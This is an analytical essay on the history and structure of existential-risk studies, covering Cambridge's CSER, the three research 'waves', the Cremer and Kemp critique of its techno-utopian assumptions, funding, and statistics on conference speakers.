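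AI also has its own institutes, and some people who helped to create the wider Cambridge literature have moved to them. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's executive director when he and Currie wrote their introduction, but the 2025 paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues gives his affiliation as Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The report for UNDRR lists Maas, who co-wrote the paper on boring apocalypses, under the Institute for Law and AI. Two cases cannot show how common such moves are.

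Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as bias. About 83% of collaborations stayed within a single field. If researchers chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50% with fields of equal size, or 68% if one field had four-fifths of the researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found a similar separation in what people write about. Most papers in each field never refer to the other field, including 75% of those in AI ethics.

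These studies show that AI safety has become a distinct research community, but they compare it with AI ethics, not with research on pandemics or volcanoes. Jehn and colleagues found that papers on AI share many references with the founding works on existential risk, which is some evidence of a connection to the wider field. However, they searched only for documents that use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Their data also leaves out websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, where much technical research on AI safety appears, and the researchers who publish there may have less to do with the wider field.

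AI safety supports the case for specialised fields in one important respect. Roytburg still counts existential risk among the field's central concerns, so the perspective survived the move into a technical subject. It is less clear that the study of other threats could develop the same way, because AI has a large and fast-growing industry that can employ safety researchers, whereas no comparable industry exists for supervolcanoes. The divide between AI safety and AI ethics also shows that specialists can lose contact even with people who study the same machines, which makes it harder to believe that they will keep up with research on food supplies or nuclear war.

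### Neglect and missed connections

If every discipline is responsible for a perspective, applying it may be nobody's job. Jehn and colleagues found that many fields mention existential or global catastrophic risk only as a discussion point in research about something else. Even in their collection, the work on climate change comes mostly from catastrophic-risk researchers thinking about climate, and less often from climate scientists thinking about global catastrophe.

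A risk can have a home discipline and still get too little attention. Pandemics have epidemiology and much of medicine, and Kuhlemann would count them as "sexy". Yet Pielke, in *Catastrophes of the 21st Century*, suggests that American presidents may have overlooked them before Covid-19 partly because academics had paid them too little attention. A discipline of existential-risk studies would not necessarily have corrected this, because its members would also have to choose among many dangers.

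Governments can reduce neglect by requiring existing organisations to assess these risks. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to assess AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes together. In its *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to a British parliamentary committee, CSER likewise offered methods that ordinary government departments could use to identify and prepare for extreme risks. A single assessment can easily be ignored, so Jehn and colleagues recommend regular reviews like those of the UN's climate panel, whose reports let scientists pool what they know while staying in their own disciplines.

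The other objection is that specialists will miss interactions between risks, which could make up much of the danger, as the example of an eruption and a pandemic in the same century showed. But putting people in one field does not ensure that they study these interactions, and people in the general field have often separated the risks too. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay by a former fellow of the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, criticizes the community for treating AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly independent "cause areas". The initiative had sorted its own summer fellows into groups on roughly these lines.

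Even a dedicated discipline could not foresee every shock. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the global system is too complex for anyone to know all its connections, so surprises are inevitable. Some protective measures work without such knowledge. Growing a wider range of staple crops, for example, helps protect the food supply against many shocks, including ones nobody has predicted. Agricultural scientists can develop this measure whether or not they think of themselves as existential-risk researchers.

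They may still need someone to tell them why it matters beyond the next harvest. Nine of the twelve people who wrote the Arnscheidt paper worked at CSER, as did Mani, who helped bring the disaster researchers' question to volcanoes. Both projects depended on ideas from established fields, but the people who connected those ideas mostly worked at a dedicated centre. A perspective shared by many disciplines probably needs some people who are paid to spread it, even if it doesn't need a discipline of its own.

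## The case for rebuilding the field on different assumptions

People who want existential-risk studies to become a discipline or a shared perspective mostly don't question its founding ideas. Some researchers think those ideas are the problem. They argue that the field took its definition of catastrophe, its priorities and its way of calculating from a small circle of philosophers and technologists whose values most people would reject. If they are right, both a new discipline and a perspective shared with other subjects would inherit these flaws.

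Two texts in the centre's anthology make this case. Beard and Torres's history, first published in 2020, explains where the assumptions came from. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that researchers should stop relying on those assumptions.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the start of the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and think two beliefs shaped its early years. One was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, for example by living much longer or becoming far more intelligent. The other was total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible, including by bringing more happy people into existence.

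Together these beliefs make the stakes enormous. In 2003 Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people. That makes 10<sup>23</sup> people per century, or about 10<sup>38</sup> if our descendants turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to worry about every event that could prevent such a future, including events that kill nobody. The beliefs also explain why enthusiasts for technology founded a field about its dangers. The inventions they hoped for could kill everyone, so they needed to learn how to develop them safely.

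Researchers in this transhumanist wave traced each danger from its trigger to the final disaster and looked for points where people could intervene. They also tried to learn about the future from their own place in history. The philosopher John Leslie defended a "doomsday argument", in which people regard themselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. Perhaps 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 100 trillion. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is 500 times greater if the total is 200 billion, so people who know they are among them should favour the smaller total by 500 to one. Outsiders are generally sceptical of such arguments.

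The longtermist wave came with effective altruism, which grew quickly after 2009. Its members first focused on global poverty. Some then reasoned that most people who will ever live have not yet been born, so anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should try to improve the far future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead set out this view, longtermism, in a doctoral thesis. Effective altruists choose problems by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one is. Many settled on AI safety because few people were working on it and more work seemed likely to help, whether or not they thought AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe.

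The systems wave brought in people from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy. In an early paper from 2014, Seth Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined the idea of planetary boundaries with the study of existential risk. They asked how far global systems could change before humanity would probably fail to adapt.

Many researchers in this wave also reject the aim of maximising future value. Kuhlemann, for instance, thinks extinction would be bad because of the harm to living people, not because of the happy lives that would never begin. On her view, a disaster that kills nearly everyone is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, so the distinction that Parfit and Bostrom emphasised loses most of its importance.

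Beard and Torres compare the waves on four criteria:

| Criterion | Transhumanist wave | Longtermist wave | Systems wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of existential risk | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value | No agreed definition; many authors simply name an outcome, such as extinction |
| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Doing the most good, above all for future people | Several ethical views, with more concern for people alive now |
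| Classification | By outcome and by direct cause | By importance, neglectedness and tractability | By vulnerability, exposure, the system at risk or the chance to intervene |
| Methods | Causal chains; reasoning from humanity's place in time | Expected-value calculations, subjective probabilities and expert surveys | Systems theory, with methods from disaster studies and policy analysis |

### How well the wave history holds up

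Beard and Torres place themselves in the systems wave, so their history ends with their own approach. They end their account of each of the two earlier waves with a passage on its limitations, but include no such passage for their own. They admit that effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large part of the field in 2020, possibly a clear majority, so the newest wave was probably not the largest.

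Beard and Torres also warn that the waves are not cohesive social groups, and their own examples show that the waves classify ideas better than people. Owen Cotton-Barratt co-wrote the longtermist definition of existential risk in 2015, yet his later scheme for sorting protective measures into prevention, response and resilience appears under the systems wave. So does a paper by Bostrom, although Beard and Torres think it still concentrates on hazards. The waves also overlap in time, since Baum and Handoh published their systems paper a year before the longtermist definition.

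Even the Cambridge centre was divided. In 2023 researchers from several institutions met at a workshop run by the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and drew up *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, a call for more variety in the field (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). In the online discussion that followed, an unnamed commenter who described CSER's internal meetings wrote that much of the centre was indifferent to, or disagreed with, the unorthodox approach outsiders associate with it. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it fits the overlaps in the published work.

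Beard and Torres call the waves paradigms in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and define a paradigm as a set of concepts and practices. Kuhn often meant something stronger, which he described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as an achievement so convincing that a whole community models its later work on it. In his account, scientists then stop arguing about foundations until they find too many results they cannot explain and a new paradigm replaces the old one.

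The transhumanist wave comes closest to being a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because Bostrom's paper gave researchers a definition and a programme of work. But most of them moved into the longtermist wave by joining effective altruism, not because a string of predictions had failed. The systems approach later developed alongside longtermism without replacing it. Kuhn thought that rival schools arguing about foundations were typical of a science that had not yet acquired its first paradigm, and that description fits existential-risk studies better than a series of three paradigms does.

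In the chapter, Beard and Torres call the longtermist and systems approaches "in many ways incompatible", yet hope to show that seemingly contradictory claims offer complementary perspectives on one problem. A hypothetical choice shows how the approaches could be both incompatible and complementary. Suppose a government can either save 10,000 lives for certain or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million.

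- If only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, lowering the risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so the government should save the 10,000.
- If the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate count equally, lowering the risk is worth 10 billion lives.

Longtermists and their critics cannot both be right about what the government should do. But both need to know whether the measure lowers the risk by one in a million, and someone who studies fragile food supplies might help them find out. The two approaches can complement each other in explaining how catastrophes happen, even if they lead to conflicting decisions about which risks deserve funding.

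### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted their critique of the field in December 2021, they were at two of its leading centres, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. They begin by describing what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they find in the field's most cited papers and best-known books. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the claim that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the very long run. They present it as an ideal type, so an author can fit it without accepting every part.

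Their next premise is that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. These surveys covered only philosophers and members of one association, so they are weak evidence about the general public. Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that when scholars are unsure which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to rely on one unusual combination of beliefs in a matter that affects everybody.

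They then argue that these values are hidden in the definition of existential risk. Because Bostrom counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would fall into the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020) the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord avoids specifying humanity's "potential". He proposes that people first make themselves safe from existential risk and then take their time deciding what future they want. Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong order, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what it consists of. They make an exception for extinction, which would rule out almost every future anyone might want.

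The definition in turn affects priorities. Researchers who look for a single event that could end humanity's prospects will favour threats for which they can tell a complete story. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this is easier for AI than for climate change, because there is less evidence to constrain the story. They would rather ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given society's existing weaknesses.

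They also accuse techno-utopian authors of treating technical progress as unstoppable, and therefore of recommending research on safe AI rather than a ban or a delay. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. The treaty shows that restraint is possible, but it is weak evidence that restraint would work for technologies with much larger commercial rewards.

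Their last premise is that studying extinction can itself do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they later kept, and it is hard to think of a bigger emergency than human extinction. Cremer and Kemp's main example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers what to do if some future invention would by default devastate civilisation. He discusses worldwide surveillance, including "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Bostrom proposed this only in case such inventions exist, and he warned that despots could misuse it, so the paper is less of a recommendation than Cremer and Kemp imply. Their worry about how a government might use the paper is still reasonable, since he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications.

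Cremer and Kemp would replace the techno-utopian approach with one that separates science from ethics. Scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, while philosophers would discuss why extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth having. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, adopt risk-assessment methods from climate science and disaster research, and recruit people with more varied backgrounds. Citizens' assemblies would judge the resulting policies.

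Separating the study of extinction from the ethics of it would give the field a smaller but sounder core. Researchers could study extinction together without agreeing on why it would be bad, just as doctors study heart disease without agreeing on why death is bad. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that this could never be done completely, because somebody has to decide which risks are worth taking. The separation would also move stagnation and permanent tyranny, two of the outcomes that made Bostrom's concept distinctive, from the science into philosophy.

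Other people at Cambridge shared some of their doubts. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), an article CSER announced six months later, says the field urgently needs to reflect on how it defines itself.

### Replies to the critics

Ord's book argues that people with very different moral views have reason to care about existential risk, which is one answer to the charge of narrowness. They may feel obligations to other generations, for example, or think that a civilisation should be prudent, just as a person should. Beard and Torres likewise accept that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, although most give it less weight than utilitarians do.

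Cremer and Kemp reply that these are reasons to prevent extinction but don't show that most of what matters lies in the far future. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma involved, not because it would prevent future births. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. If nearly all moral theories condemn extinction, researchers can study it together without accepting transhumanism. But they still have no shared reason to spend more on a tiny chance of extinction than on a disease that is killing people now.

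Defenders can also point out that the field owes much to its founders, and that the founders' unusual values do not make their concepts less useful. Cremer and Kemp themselves credit the techno-utopian approach with establishing the subject and drawing attention to it. The critics' own concepts often depend on earlier ones. Liu and his co-authors' "existential vulnerability", for example, modifies an idea that Bostrom had made precise.

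The money is harder to assess. Beard and Torres include CSER among the centres that effective altruists helped to found, so the movement supported some of its own critics. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given the following sums:

- $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential
- $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness
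- over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks

Few other donors would have paid for such work on this scale. The same figures support the complaint that one movement's priorities strongly influenced what researchers studied.

Dependence on a few donors can also discourage criticism. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that some colleagues, often senior ones, had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether their fears were justified. William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, replied that he was keen to fund critical work, and another funder promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. But scholars may censor themselves even when donors are tolerant.

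Cremer and Kemp are more vulnerable to the objection that nobody has shown their approach works better. They concede that the field still has no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach. They also claim that the techno-utopian approach is especially likely to produce harmful policies, but say in the same passage that they will not compare it with others. Without that comparison, readers can see that the danger exists but can't tell whether it is unusually large.

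A commenter called Rubi similarly complained under Cremer's post that the paper asserted several of its criticisms without arguing for them. Rubi also thought it ignored the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. This is a serious gap, because an assembly could represent everyone alive and still leave out the people with the most to lose from extinction. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures, which gives Cremer and Kemp some evidence that ordinary citizens would act responsibly. But climate change is already visible, and the same people might care less about a danger nobody has yet seen.

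The systems wave has a similar problem. Beard and Torres describe Baum and Handoh's framework as underdeveloped and applied only informally. Researchers could test the rival approaches on smaller disasters, for instance by checking whether studies of vulnerability anticipated the wider effects of Covid-19 better than studies of viruses did.

Futerman and colleagues argue instead that because the evidence is too sparse to favour any one approach, researchers should pursue several and learn from their disagreements. The 18 signatories included Beard, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and David Thorstad of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. GCRI, which Baum founded, also supports a pluralistic field. The signatories admit that variety has drawbacks, including more conflict and slower agreement on priorities. These drawbacks are serious for a would-be discipline, because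 its members need enough agreement about methods to recognise bad work.

John Halstead, who wrote about cooling the planet in the 2018 special issue, objected that nobody wants every kind of diversity. He suspected that such appeals were meant to draw effective altruism into left-wing movements. One of the people behind the statement strongly denied this and pointed to the papers by Liu's and Avin's groups as typical Cambridge work with no such aim, but agreed that it was difficult to decide whom and what to exclude. Halstead's objection deserves an answer whether or not he was right about motives, and the statement gives no rule for rejecting a poor method.

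### What the critics have argued since

In *Afterword*, the closing chapter of the centre's textbook, Beard (2023) repeats the wave history but accepts that it is "by no means universally shared". Beard also states more clearly what the systems wave stands for. Its members disagree about ethics and methods, but they have often come to see risk as emerging from complex systems through feedback and sudden changes. That view could serve as a common core, though researchers on systemic risk already share it. Beard has since pursued the idea in the 2025 paper with Arnscheidt.

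In the chapter with Beard, Torres credited the longtermist approach with valuable insights, but Torres has since become more hostile to the earlier waves. According to the Wikipedia article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" to criticise seven philosophies that they regard as related, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The criticism therefore covers the sources of both of the first two waves.

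In her 2021 post, Cremer called for institutional changes, including protection for whistle-blowers, more open funding decisions and less reliance on technology billionaires. She returned to the subject in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an article published after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes. According to a reader's summary posted where Griffes (2023) shared the article, she did not regard longtermism or utilitarianism as the main reason for what Bankman-Fried did. If she is right, changing moral theories would not be enough to prevent similar failures.

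Kemp has applied the democratic argument to extreme climate risks. Replying to two critics of their work on climate catastrophe, Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022) that the assessment and governance of these risks must be legitimate and democratic.

In 2024 Kemp and Ord both signed a statement of principles published by CSER, as did Beard, Rees and Tallinn. The signatories agreed that scientific methods and peer review are essential for identifying new threats, but that everyone must have a say in how society responds. This is close to the division between science and ethics that Cremer and Kemp had proposed. The statement was probably easier to agree on because it does not define existential risk or specify how much future lives should count.

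## Who spoke at the conferences and from which disciplines

CSER published full programmes for the 2022 and 2024 conferences. For the three earlier ones it published lists of selected speakers, thirteen for 2016, nine for 2018 and fourteen for 2020. The lists are incomplete; Francesco Calogero, for example, spoke in 2020 but is missing from the summary list on CSER's website.

The 2016 list is probably the least complete, because it names only keynote speakers. The organisers also set aside sessions on the second day for graduate students and early and mid-career researchers, according to the call for papers on the website of CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre (CRASSH, 2016). Some of those speakers later wrote for the special issue of *Futures*. CSER links eight of the issue's papers, including one about Korean cities, to its page on the 2016 conference.

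Little is known about the audiences. The only attendance figure comes from an artist who attended in 2018 and wrote that CSER had invited about eighty people. CSER limited attendance in 2020, and the 2024 conference sold out, but CSER published no totals. The counts below therefore cover only the speakers, who may differ considerably from the audience.

### Speakers by country, sector and field

The table follows four rules:

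- Each person counts once per year, under the first organisation CSER printed beside their name.
- Country means the place where that organisation is based, whatever the speaker's nationality. UN bodies, international networks and organisations without an obvious base have their own row.
- A speaker's field comes from their post, biography or talk title, or failing that from what they are known for.
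- The 2022 column covers the main programme and omits the lightning talks, because CSER printed no affiliations for them. The 2024 column covers the talks in the five sessions and omits the keynote, chairs, panels and posters.

| | 2016 (selected) | 2018 (selected) | 2020 (selected) | 2022 (main programme) | 2024 (session talks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speakers** | 13 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 27 |
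| At the University of Cambridge | 2 | – | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| **Country** | | | | | |
| United Kingdom | 6 | – | 4 | 18 | 9 |
| Rest of Europe | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| United States | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside Europe and North America | 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| International or unclear | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Sector** | | | | | |
| University | 7 | – | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Government or international body | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | 1 |
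| Charity, think tank, academy or other non-profit | 5 | – | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Company or consortium | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Field** | | | | | |
| Natural science, medicine, engineering or computing | 6 | – | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Social science, law or policy | 6 | – | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Humanities | 1 | – | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Media or unclear | 0 | – | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The dashes for 2018 are there because CSER gave names without affiliations.

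Some of the placements are debatable. Anders Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience but appears under humanities for 2020 because his Oxford institute belonged to the philosophy faculty. Oliver Letwin counts as a university speaker in 2022 because he was a visiting professor at King's College London, although CSER surely invited him for his experience in government. The field rows are the least certain, so only large differences in them are meaningful.

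In 2022, 13 of the 24 main speakers were at the University of Cambridge, 12 of them listed under CSER. Two of the 12 were affiliates with careers elsewhere. Shin-Shin Hua was a competition lawyer, and CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022*, an account of the second day, places Julius Weitzdörfer at the university in Hagen, Germany. Another 23 people gave lightning talks. Even if none of them worked at Cambridge, the university supplied more than a quarter of that year's speakers. In 2024 it supplied 5 of the 27 people who gave session talks, so the open call seems to have reduced its share.

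The speakers' fields also changed greatly. Scientists, doctors, engineers and computer scientists made up nearly half of the selected speakers in 2016 and 2020, but only about a fifth of those counted in 2022 and 2024. The real fall may be smaller, since a short list of highlights tends to favour eminent scientists. Keynote speakers allow a fairer comparison. Six of the thirteen in 2016 were scientists or AI researchers. The six in 2022 were a researcher on inclusive AI development, a colonel in the Ministry of Defence's futures team, an AIDS campaigner, a journalist, a UN official and a former politician.

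Scientists still took part in 2022, but mostly in the seven-minute lightning talks, which CSER says took place online. Michael Cassidy, for example, spoke about very large volcanic eruptions, and Dennis Bushnell about salt-tolerant plants as a source of food and energy. People who work on policy, foresight and communication gave most of the longer talks. They can move between threats more easily than hazard specialists can, which suits a meeting about catastrophes in general. But if few hazard specialists give full-length talks, the field will depend on second-hand knowledge of the hazards.

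In 2024, almost as many session speakers came from charities and think tanks as from universities. That is unusual for an academic discipline, where most people at the main conference work at universities and need publications to advance. Think-tank staff may have just as much expertise, but their employers usually want recommendations more than contributions to theory.

### The 2024 programme in detail

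CSER's 2024 programme is the best one to examine closely, because the meeting had an open call and the programme gives nearly everyone's organisation. Twenty-seven people gave 25 talks, in five sessions of five, with two speakers for two of the talks.

Five speakers were from Cambridge. Freya Jephcott discussed why public health services struggle to notice slow-moving threats, and Mel Cowans discussed terrorism and information that is dangerous to publish. Sabuhi Essa presented work on floods in the Himalayas, Catherine Rhodes presented a framework for analysing how the world governs catastrophic risks, and Apolline Taillandier gave the paper on liberalism after the end of the world. CSER listed only Jephcott and Rhodes as affiliated with it.

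People from the centre gave only 2 of the 25 talks, but they made up 5 of the 10 session chairs and, if affiliates count, 6 of the 11 panellists. Organisers usually invite chairs and panellists. The small share of talks suggests that by 2024 enough outsiders had work to present to fill a conference, even if the centre still chose the subjects.

The share on AI depends on which part of the programme one counts.

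| 2024 programme | Total | "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title | Presenter's organisation clearly based outside Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 25 | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Posters | 30 | 8 (27%) | 4 (13%) |
| Both | 55 | 10 (18%) | 7 (13%) |

The posters are numbered up to 31, but there is no number 4. Counting titles is crude and misses a talk on converging technologies and a poster on autonomous weapons that were probably also about AI, but the difference between talks and posters is still large. None of the five sessions was about AI, so a speaker on the subject had to fit it under another heading. The posters included two open groups for any topic, and AI also appeared in every themed group except history. The share of posters about AI is close to the quarter of publications that Jehn and colleagues found to be about AI, so the posters may be a better guide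 than the talks to what people in the field were working on.

AI had been more prominent in the main programme two years earlier, in 2022, when five of the 24 main speakers discussed it. Three of that year's 24 lightning talks were also about AI, including one on deceptive AI. The organisers evidently had no fixed idea of how much of the field AI should take up.

The three talks from outside Europe and North America came from Israel, New Zealand and South Africa, and the four posters from India, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. A more generous count would add four talks, for a total of 7 out of 25. Frank Gerits of Utrecht had a second post in Bloemfontein, South Africa, and one of the two speakers from the foresight network IARAN had one in Mexico. The other two talks were by Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, on Latin America's role in managing catastrophic risk, and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, on the spread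 of AI in the global South. The programme does not list where their organisations are based.

Two of the thirteen keynote speakers in 2016 were based outside Europe and North America, in Australia and Pakistan. The share was slightly smaller in 2024, but the numbers are too small to show a decline. The subject matter did change. Several talks in 2024 dealt with Africa, Latin America or the Himalayas, though some of the people who gave them worked in Cambridge or Utrecht.

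The fifth session was mainly about history. Besides the talks on cities and on liberalism, Gerits traced the politics of environmental risk between rich and poor countries, and Lukas Schemper of Berlin described a century of joint attempts by governments to deal with natural disasters. Tanja Hichert, from a centre for sustainability studies, spoke on African perspectives. The session made up a fifth of the talks only because every session had five. Few other historians had come forward, and only two of the 30 posters were on the session's theme, one of them on the history of communities living in river deltas.

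Philosophers were much less visible, although they did much to found the field. No talk in 2024 was clearly about moral philosophy. Almost the only contribution on it was a poster by Kritika Maheshwari of TU Delft, about whether humanity's potential matters morally in the way Bostrom's definition of existential risk assumes.

### Who came back

If existential-risk studies has a stable community, some of the same people should speak at more than one conference. The selected lists for 2016, 2018 and 2020 contain 33 names from outside the centre, only two of which reappear in the full programmes for 2022 and 2024. Matthew Rendall, who had discussed discounting in 2018, gave a lightning talk on nuclear war in 2022. Sandberg spoke in 2020, gave two lightning talks in 2022 (one on the ethics of engineering volcanoes) and joined a panel in 2024. None of the eleven outside keynote speakers from 2016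 spoke in 2022 or 2024.

The two full programmes allow a better test. In 2022, 47 people spoke in the main programme or the lightning talks. By coincidence, 47 people also had a part in the 2024 programme as speakers, respondents, chairs or panellists. Seven people were in both groups:

- Jessica Bland, Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram, all from CSER
- Matt Boyd, who runs a research company in New Zealand
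- James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank
- Jenty Kirsch-Wood of the UN disaster office
- Sandberg

An eighth, Ross Tieman, came back with a poster.

Seven out of 47 is a small share, but it understates how many people kept in touch. Organisers often look for new speakers, and CSER changed its themes each time. Beard and Rhodes said that one purpose of the 2018 conference was to maintain connections with other research communities, so some turnover was intended. People can also attend without speaking. Ariel Conn went to the 2018 conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI April 2018 Newsletter* (2018), but did not speak at one until 2022.

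Other contacts continued outside the conferences. Sam Weiss Evans appears in the conference lists only once, as a keynote speaker in 2016, but he became a visiting researcher at the centre for most of a year from September 2018, according to CSER (2018). He was finishing a book on how to govern security concerns in science and helping to set up a collaboration with MIT and the US National Academies.

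Organisations returned more reliably than individuals.

| Organisation | What it does | Appearances |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | Helps governments prepare for disasters | Keynote in 2022, session chair in 2024 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | Studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe | Lightning talks in 2022 by its co-founder David Denkenberger and by Tieman; a talk and two posters in 2024 |
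| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advises the British government on extreme risks | Two panellists in 2022, one in 2024 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Works with international institutions in Geneva | Panellist in 2022, respondent to the keynote in 2024 |
| Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm | Researches long-term social questions | Speaker in 2020; a panellist and a poster in 2024 |
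| Future of Life Institute | Works to reduce risks from powerful technologies | Keynote and sponsorship in 2016, poster in 2024 |

None of these organisations is a university department. Most of them exist to reduce large risks or to think about the long term, so the subject is part of their work, and they can send someone else if their previous speaker has left. A visiting ecologist or lawyer has no such reason to return. Kyoto University comes closest to an exception. In 2018 a doctoral student from its graduate school of human survivability was planning a visit to the centre to work on solar storms, and in 2024 another researcher from the school brought a poster on the radiation that solar storms cause aboard aircraft.

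The research on food is the best evidence that some participants were building on earlier work. Denkenberger co-wrote two of the papers connected with the 2016 conference. In 2022 he spoke about how much food the world could produce after a catastrophe, and Alix Pham asked whether people could live on a balanced diet if the sky went dark. In 2024 Juan García Martínez reviewed a decade of research on foods for such catastrophes, and posters covered the remaining questions of how to distribute food if infrastructure fails and how much extra land farmers could plant. The titles show people working through parts of one problem in a sensible order, though not how good the research was. Boyd also continued his earlier work. He argued in 2022 for putting existential risks into national risk assessments, and in 2024 he assessed how well New Zealand would cope with a nuclear war elsewhere.

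Most of the people who returned to the Cambridge conferences already worked on catastrophe or disaster for a living. The conferences have a small community of such people, many of whom work outside universities.

### Disciplines that stayed, visited or kept away

Disaster risk reduction grew the most as a subject at the conferences. It was one of several subjects represented in 2018, had a keynote by 2022, and had a whole session in 2024, when Mami Mizutori, a former head of the UN disaster office, gave the conference keynote. CSER's own researchers and government futures teams also made foresight a regular subject. History was introduced late, but it had more talks than most subjects had ever had.

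Rowan Douglas gave the only talk on reinsurance (the business of insuring insurers), and it made an impression. Barnes, who attended in 2016, described it in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?* (2017), a list of lessons from other subjects. Douglas explained how insurers began using computer models of catastrophes in the 1990s, although many people in the business had thought the risk impossible to quantify. When modellers revised their estimate of how fast hurricanes lose energy over the American coast, prices moved quickly. In 2011, disasters were very expensive but prices held, because the losses were within the range the models had allowed for.

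This was a good example of experts trusting a model over the latest bad year, as researchers on rare catastrophes also need to do. The lesson transfers only partly, because modellers can check a hurricane forecast against the next season. No insurer appears in the full programmes for 2022 or 2024. The closest was Ginns's 2022 talk on what governments can learn from risk management in companies. There was little economics in general. One poster in 2024 dealt with the financial sector, and no talk was mainly about prices, markets or growth.

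Ecologists became less prominent in a different way. Barnes recalled a lecture on the Snake River in the American north-west, where scientists spent $250 million finding out why the salmon were disappearing. They concluded that removing dams would not be enough to save the fish, but publicity and investment still focused on the dams. Another speaker cited an experiment on climate cooperation, which found that people cooperate much less when they are unsure where a dangerous threshold lies than when they are unsure how bad it would be to cross it.

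The conferences continued to cover damage to nature, but lawyers now presented some of the work. Daniel Bertram asked in 2022 whether international criminal law could prevent ecological collapse, and in 2024 Reuben Makomere, of the law faculty at the University of Tasmania, presented a poster on governing the oceans as marine life changes. They may well have relied on good ecology, but ecologists no longer attended and so couldn't correct any mistakes.

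Technical AI researchers spoke in 2016 and 2022 but had little part in the 2024 talks. One reason may be that AI safety had gained acceptance among mainstream AI researchers. Barnes wrote that in about five years it had gone from a topic that could get someone labelled a crackpot to one that leading researchers openly supported. In a talk at the 2016 conference, Victoria Krakovna partly credited a relaxed private conference in Puerto Rico and a list of research problems that mainstream AI researchers could recognise as their own. She recommended presenting more papers at ordinary machine-learning conferences, and researchers who did so had less need of a general meeting in Cambridge.

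### Why these people and not others

CSER invited all the main speakers to the first conferences, choosing them to fit its themes. This could bring in people an open call would probably have missed, but someone invited for one theme had no particular reason to return for the next. In 2020, the themes included who does scientific research and why, and Parkinson (2020), in *Science governance*, asked whether the way society governs science makes existential risks worse.

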